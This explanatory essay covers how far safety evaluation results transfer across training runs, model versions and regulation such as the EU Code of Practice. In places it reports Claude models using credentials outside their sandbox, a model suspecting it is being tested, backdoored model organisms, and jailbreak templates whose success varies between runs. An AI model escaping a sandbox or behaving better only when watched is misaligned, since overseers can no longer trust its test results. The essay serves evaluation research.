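| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 75 | 4% |

The first row is the usual situation for frontier models. Testing one model on a million prompts measures its behavior very precisely, but the sample size is still 1 for any claim about the recipe.

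The runs also have to be independent. All 150 of Chang and colleagues' models tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests, but each base model appears twice, so it is safer to count 75 independent runs. With 75 runs, the 4% bound on the failure rate applies only to the average over the 25 pretraining datasets. Each dataset had only three runs, which gives a bound of 63%. If one dataset had a failure rate of 60% and the others had no failures, the average would still be only 2.4%.

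Rare failures are even harder to assess. One of the 512 maze agents trained to reach a white line had a strong preference that no other capable agent shared. If such agents occur once in 512 runs on average, ten runs would have about a 2% chance of including one, and a researcher would need about 1,530 runs for a 95% chance. The rate is also very uncertain because it is based on a single case, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

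When a result is a score rather than a pass or fail, the usual error bar reflects only the limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that compared fine-tuning recipes using a single run of each. When the researchers later repeated one recipe with new seeds, the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance. Some of the differences they had reported were too small for their method to detect.

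### Why more post-training seeds can't replace more base models

A developer who wants to know how models trained with a given recipe behave on average can repeat all of training or only post-training. Repeating only post-training takes much less compute. In Chang and colleagues' study, pretraining a model with a billion weights took about 745 hours of H200 GPU time, and post-training took about 30.

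Suppose the developer pretrains $n_B$ base models and post-trains each one with $n_P$ seeds. Let $\sigma_B$ be the standard deviation that comes from the base model and $\sigma_P$ the one that comes from post-training. The standard error of the average is then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_B\,n_P}}.$$

Extra post-training seeds shrink only the second term. In the study, the score was the percentage of disguised harmful requests that a model failed to refuse, with $\sigma_B = 2.7$ points and $\sigma_P = 2.1$ points. For one model, this gives $\sqrt{7.29+4.41}$, or about 3.4 points. The results in the table use the unrounded figures.

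| Base models | Post-training seeds on each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 |

With one base model, the error can't fall below 2.7 points, however many times the developer repeats post-training. Adding a second base model reduces it to 2.4 points. For the same cost, the developer could do about 26 more post-training runs on the first base model, but that would reduce the error only to 2.7 points. Reducing it to 1 point takes at least eight base models.

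The confidence interval for the difference between the two variances includes zero, so we can't tell from these data whether $\sigma_B$ is larger than $\sigma_P$. The argument holds either way, because if base models differ at all, running more post-training seeds can't remove the uncertainty that those differences cause.

An error of 3.44 points is about as large as the differences such a study tries to measure, since the 25 datasets' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, 23% of the comparisons reversed the order given by the six-model averages.

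Findings about particular attacks carry over to other models less well than average rates do. Part of the test combined harmful requests with 91 templates, which are standard ways of disguising a request. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base but had different post-training seeds, and in 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on the first model, the order still reversed in a quarter of the comparisons with another run. A company that retrains its model and defends it against the attack that worked best on the old one may therefore miss the attack that works best on the new one.

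### What deliberately misaligned models prove

Researchers sometimes deliberately train a fault into a model to study it. They call such models *model organisms*, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. In the transfer argument, A is the model organism and B is an ordinary model.

A single model is enough to refute a claim about all models. Suppose a developer says that its safety training removes any hidden malicious behaviour. If researchers train a model to misbehave whenever it sees a certain phrase, and the behaviour survives that safety training, the claim is false. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces hidden behaviour, because the researchers deliberately trained the model to have it.

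Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, but the experiment that showed this couldn't establish whether other models would respond the same way. Schreiber and Goldstein tested other models and found that the effect was far from universal.

Model organisms can also measure how good an audit is. Suppose an audit finds the planted fault in 90% of them and never raises a false alarm. If a new model has a 10% chance of having such a fault, a clean audit lowers that chance to about 1%. The initial 10% has to come from evidence other than model organisms, and the 90% applies to the new model only if its fault would be as easy to find as a planted one. If the audit would catch natural faults only half as often, a clean result leaves a chance of nearly 6%. Faults that researchers add in a short fine-tuning run may well be easier to find than ones that develop over months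 of training, but nobody can check this without some natural examples.

### What carries over from inside a network

The claim that one direction in a model's vectors largely controls refusal can mean that models of this sort have such a direction, or that a particular list of numbers is the direction. Chang and colleagues' results support applying the general claim and the method of finding the direction to another model, but not the numbers themselves.

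This matters for monitors that read a model's internal vectors. A monitor trained on one model and attached to the next will run without an error as long as the vectors have the same length, but its scores may mean nothing. Refitting the monitor usually takes little work, and so does checking that it still responds to a few prompts where the right answer is obvious. The same check would show whether the old monitor still works on the new model, which it might if both models have the same base, because refusal directions were nearly identical across post-training seeds.

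Claims that a model lacks a feature are the least reliable to apply to another model. A researcher who finds no feature for deception in one model may have missed it because of the random seed used to train the sparse autoencoder, so the claim may be wrong even for that model.

### Earlier models in a series

The evidence developers are most likely to have is behavioural tests of an earlier release. In November 2026, Anthropic published results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment in which a model is supposed to use only the resources it has been given. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company measured how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

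| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside resources |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2's rate differs from Mythos 5's by a factor of more than 12, but it almost exactly matches the rate of Opus 5.5, which belongs to a different line of models. The shared Mythos name therefore didn't determine the rate, and Opus 5.5 would have been a better basis for predicting Mythos 5.2's rate. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 may share some recent change in post-training, but the three rates aren't enough to identify it.

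The drop from 39% probably came from a change in the training recipe, because it is much larger than the differences of a few points between runs in Chang and colleagues' study. However, that study measured another behaviour in far smaller models. With only one run of each Claude model, nobody can properly separate the effect of the recipe from variation between runs.

In this case the old evidence was too pessimistic. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) rightly presents the change as good news. But a series can also get worse, going from 3% to 39%, and a developer who relied on the earlier model's tests would learn of it from users.

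Even for a single model, a test result has to carry over to real use. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real behaviour harder to predict. The weights are the same in both settings, but a model that behaves better when it detects a test would misbehave less often in the sandbox than outside it.

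The model that outsiders test can also differ from the one that people use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, based its conclusions about Mythos 5.2 on observations from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. It had tested a snapshot that another of its reports calls "Model 3 Early". METR was measuring how well the model does AI research, an ability that probably doesn't vanish with further training. A finding about refusal would be less likely to hold for the released model, since Lu and colleagues' models lost much of their refusal during training unrelated to safety.

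### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes a rule for applying evidence about one model to another. The Code is a voluntary way for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to comply with the extra duties the AI Act places on them. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant to only a small number of providers. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text.

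A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for one type of risk at a time, if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no "materially different systemic risk scenario" for the new model.
- On light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new model never scores higher than the reference model by more than "a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
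- There are "no known differences in the model's capabilities, propensities, and safety mitigations" that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The company still has to evaluate the new model itself, but it doesn't need independent outside evaluators before release. It also doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the model afterwards or publish summaries of its safety documents, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

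In the transfer argument, the shared feature F is a matching set of capability scores and no known differences. The argument works well for risks that depend on what a model can do. If the reference model couldn't help anyone build a biological weapon even without its safeguards, a model that knows no more about biology can't either, whichever training run produced it. By similar logic, the Code exempts a model from the chapter's security duties if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

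It works less well for loss of control, another risk the chapter names, because that risk also depends on what a model tends to do. Capability benchmarks don't measure this, and McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT showed that models with nearly equal scores can behave very differently on unusual inputs. Greater capability can also come with safer behaviour. Anthropic presented Claude Mythos 5.2 as an upgrade, and it left its sandbox far less often.

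The third condition mentions propensities but covers only known differences, and a company that never measures the new model's propensities won't know of any. If the company retrained the reference model with a new seed and changed nothing else, the new model would probably meet all three conditions. Based on Chang and colleagues' figures, the difference between two such models' average non-refusal rates would have a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, and the best attack on one would usually not be the best attack on the other. Whether 4.8 points is material depends on the risk. The change in which attacks work is a reason to repeat outside red-teaming, which the rule lets a company skip.

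The Code partly addresses this by telling companies to allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information about the reference model. The AI Office, which oversees the Code for the Commission, could read this as including variation between training runs, which the appendix doesn't mention. It could also treat published evidence that reruns differ as "reasonable grounds". Adding a few propensity tests to the light-weight benchmarks would be a more direct fix. In Chang and colleagues' study, collecting and judging a model's answers to more than 6,000 prompts took less than two GPU-hours, about 0.2% of the GPU-hours used to train the model.

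The rules for choosing the reference model are fairly loose. A model qualifies if it has been through the full risk assessment, or if it was already on the market when the chapter came out in 2025 and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. In the second case, the first premise of the transfer argument, that A is safe, may never have been thoroughly tested. The rules also seem to allow chains, in which B relies on A and later serves as the reference for C. Each step permits a small increase in capability, and the appendix doesn't limit the total increase. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped, which is a long time when new models come out every few months.

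The Code handles changes in architecture better. A company's report to the AI Office has to describe the model's architecture and explain how it differs from those of the company's other models. A developer knows when it has added recurrent depth, so the change would count as a known difference. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to report monitorability voluntarily, and Constantin points out that the Code makes it part of a filing to the AI Office.

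Under the Code, evidence of danger applies to other models more easily than evidence of safety. A serious incident or near miss with a "similar" model can oblige a company to reassess its whole safety framework. This makes sense because wrongly treating a model as safe could leave a dangerous model in use, whereas a false alarm leads to some extra testing.

### Developers' own thresholds

Companies have similar rules. METR (2025) published sample text for company safety frameworks that includes a section on similarly safe or safer models. The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 separates reports on individual models from regular Risk Reports that cover all of them. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has to discuss how a new model affects the previous Risk Report if the model is "significantly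 more capable".

Anthropic seems to describe its models in the same terms. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the August 2026 report on two internal models. One is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The other is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but the jump is smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic used evidence about earlier models to assess Claude Opus 5. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic treated the model as having crossed every capability threshold that earlier models had crossed. For thresholds that Mythos had not crossed, Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be about as capable as Mythos and concluded that it hadn't crossed them either. Mowshowitz finds both steps reasonable, provided that Opus 5's lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. An error in the first step would lead to unnecessary precautions,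 but an error in the second would mean that necessary ones are missing. Mowshowitz also complains that the tests of autonomy no longer distinguish between models, which leaves the claim of similarity based largely on judgement.

A trigger based on capability would miss a model that is no more capable than its predecessor but behaves worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a case close to this. Sonnet 5 didn't extend what the company's best models could do, and Anthropic rated its alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. Sonnet 5 was more capable than those earlier models, which may account for the higher rating. Anthropic learned this by assessing Sonnet 5 itself, and a rule that applied only to the company's most capable model wouldn't have required that assessment.

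The system card for Mythos 5.2 presents its alignment risk assessment as an update to an earlier one. A section heading in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls it a "delta". This format is efficient and suits properties that the architecture or training recipe fixes. Properties that depend on the training run have no stable baseline to update, so they need to be measured in the new model.

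### When a developer can afford only one pretraining run

Much of this seems to require repeated pretraining, and frontier developers can object that they can't afford it. The largest relevant experiment supports that objection. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained a model with 7 billion weights ten times, varying only the seed for the starting weights. Each run used 256 A100 GPUs for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, which is about 15,000 A100-hours per run and 150,000 for all ten.

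Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so each of these runs, on about 210 billion tokens, used about $9\times10^{21}$ operations. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, about 1,100 times as many. At the same efficiency, one run at that threshold would take about 17 million A100-hours, and ten would take 170 million. Developers are therefore unlikely to repeat runs of that size just to measure the standard deviation between them.

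The ten runs suggest that average scores on ordinary capability tests carry over well from one run to another. The standard deviation between seeds was between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points on 12 of the 13 benchmarks, and 2.2 on the other, which had only 100 questions. But on two of the benchmarks the models were close to guessing, so their similar scores there are weak evidence that capabilities carry over. Madaan and colleagues also didn't measure refusal or any other safety behaviour.

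**Repeating the recipe at a small scale** is the most obvious substitute, but it assumes that small and large models vary in the same way, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 1.3 billion weights varied greatly in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds. They still varied substantially when the order of the data was fixed and only the starting weights changed. This seems to conflict with the small differences between the 7-billion-weight models, unless variation shrinks with size or with longer training. Small models may therefore exaggerate the variation in some properties. They can't show others at all, since a model that can't operate a computer can't break out of a sandbox. Small-scale repeats are most useful as a warning, because a behaviour that differs between small runs gives the developer a reason not to assume that it is stable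 in the large one.

**Branching late in training** takes less compute than repeating full runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model with 1.6 billion weights at 90% of its training and completed the last 10% three times on different data, which takes only a fifth more compute than a single run. The standard deviation was 0.1 points for the average score over ten tests and at most 0.9 for any individual test. On three of the five tests that both studies used, the spread was at most half as large as between Madaan and colleagues' full runs, so late branches may understate how much benchmark scores vary.

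Late branches would probably understate the variation in refusal between runs much more. They share nearly all of pretraining, and Chang and colleagues found that models with a common base fail on almost the same prompts. What a model learns early can also determine which solution it reaches, and branching late can't change that. Agreement between late branches is therefore weak evidence that a property doesn't depend on the run, though a difference between them is good evidence that it does.

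Repeating post-training with several seeds has the same limitation if the question is about the whole recipe. But the question is often about a single base model, as when a developer makes several releases from it and wants to know what post-training will do to it. The base model is then part of the recipe, so the term $\sigma_B^2/n_B$ drops out and each new seed counts as an independent run. Ten seeds without a failure would put the failure rate of further post-training runs below 26%, as long as the post-training data stay the same. Repeating post-training is probably the best value for money of any repetition, particularly now that post-training includes so much reinforcement learning.

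A developer that tests every release doesn't have to argue that results from model A apply to model B, because A and B are the same model. Properties that depend on the training run require this testing. The tests use little compute compared with training, but the most important ones also need experts and time. The EU's Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and testing methods. A developer can save some of this effort by reusing its test questions and tools, even when earlier results don't apply to the new model.

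Fresh tests can still miss rare failures and behaviour that a model shows only outside tests. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone is never enough for a critical system, and that engineers also need to know how the system works and how it fails. They doubt that anyone can know this about a large neural network, so they want the safeguards outside it.

If a developer replaces a chatbot but keeps the same filter on its outputs, the filter's weights are unchanged, so it will classify any text exactly as it did before. But the filter's error rate may change, because the new chatbot may phrase harmful answers in ways the old one never did. The developer would have to measure that rate again on text from the new chatbot.
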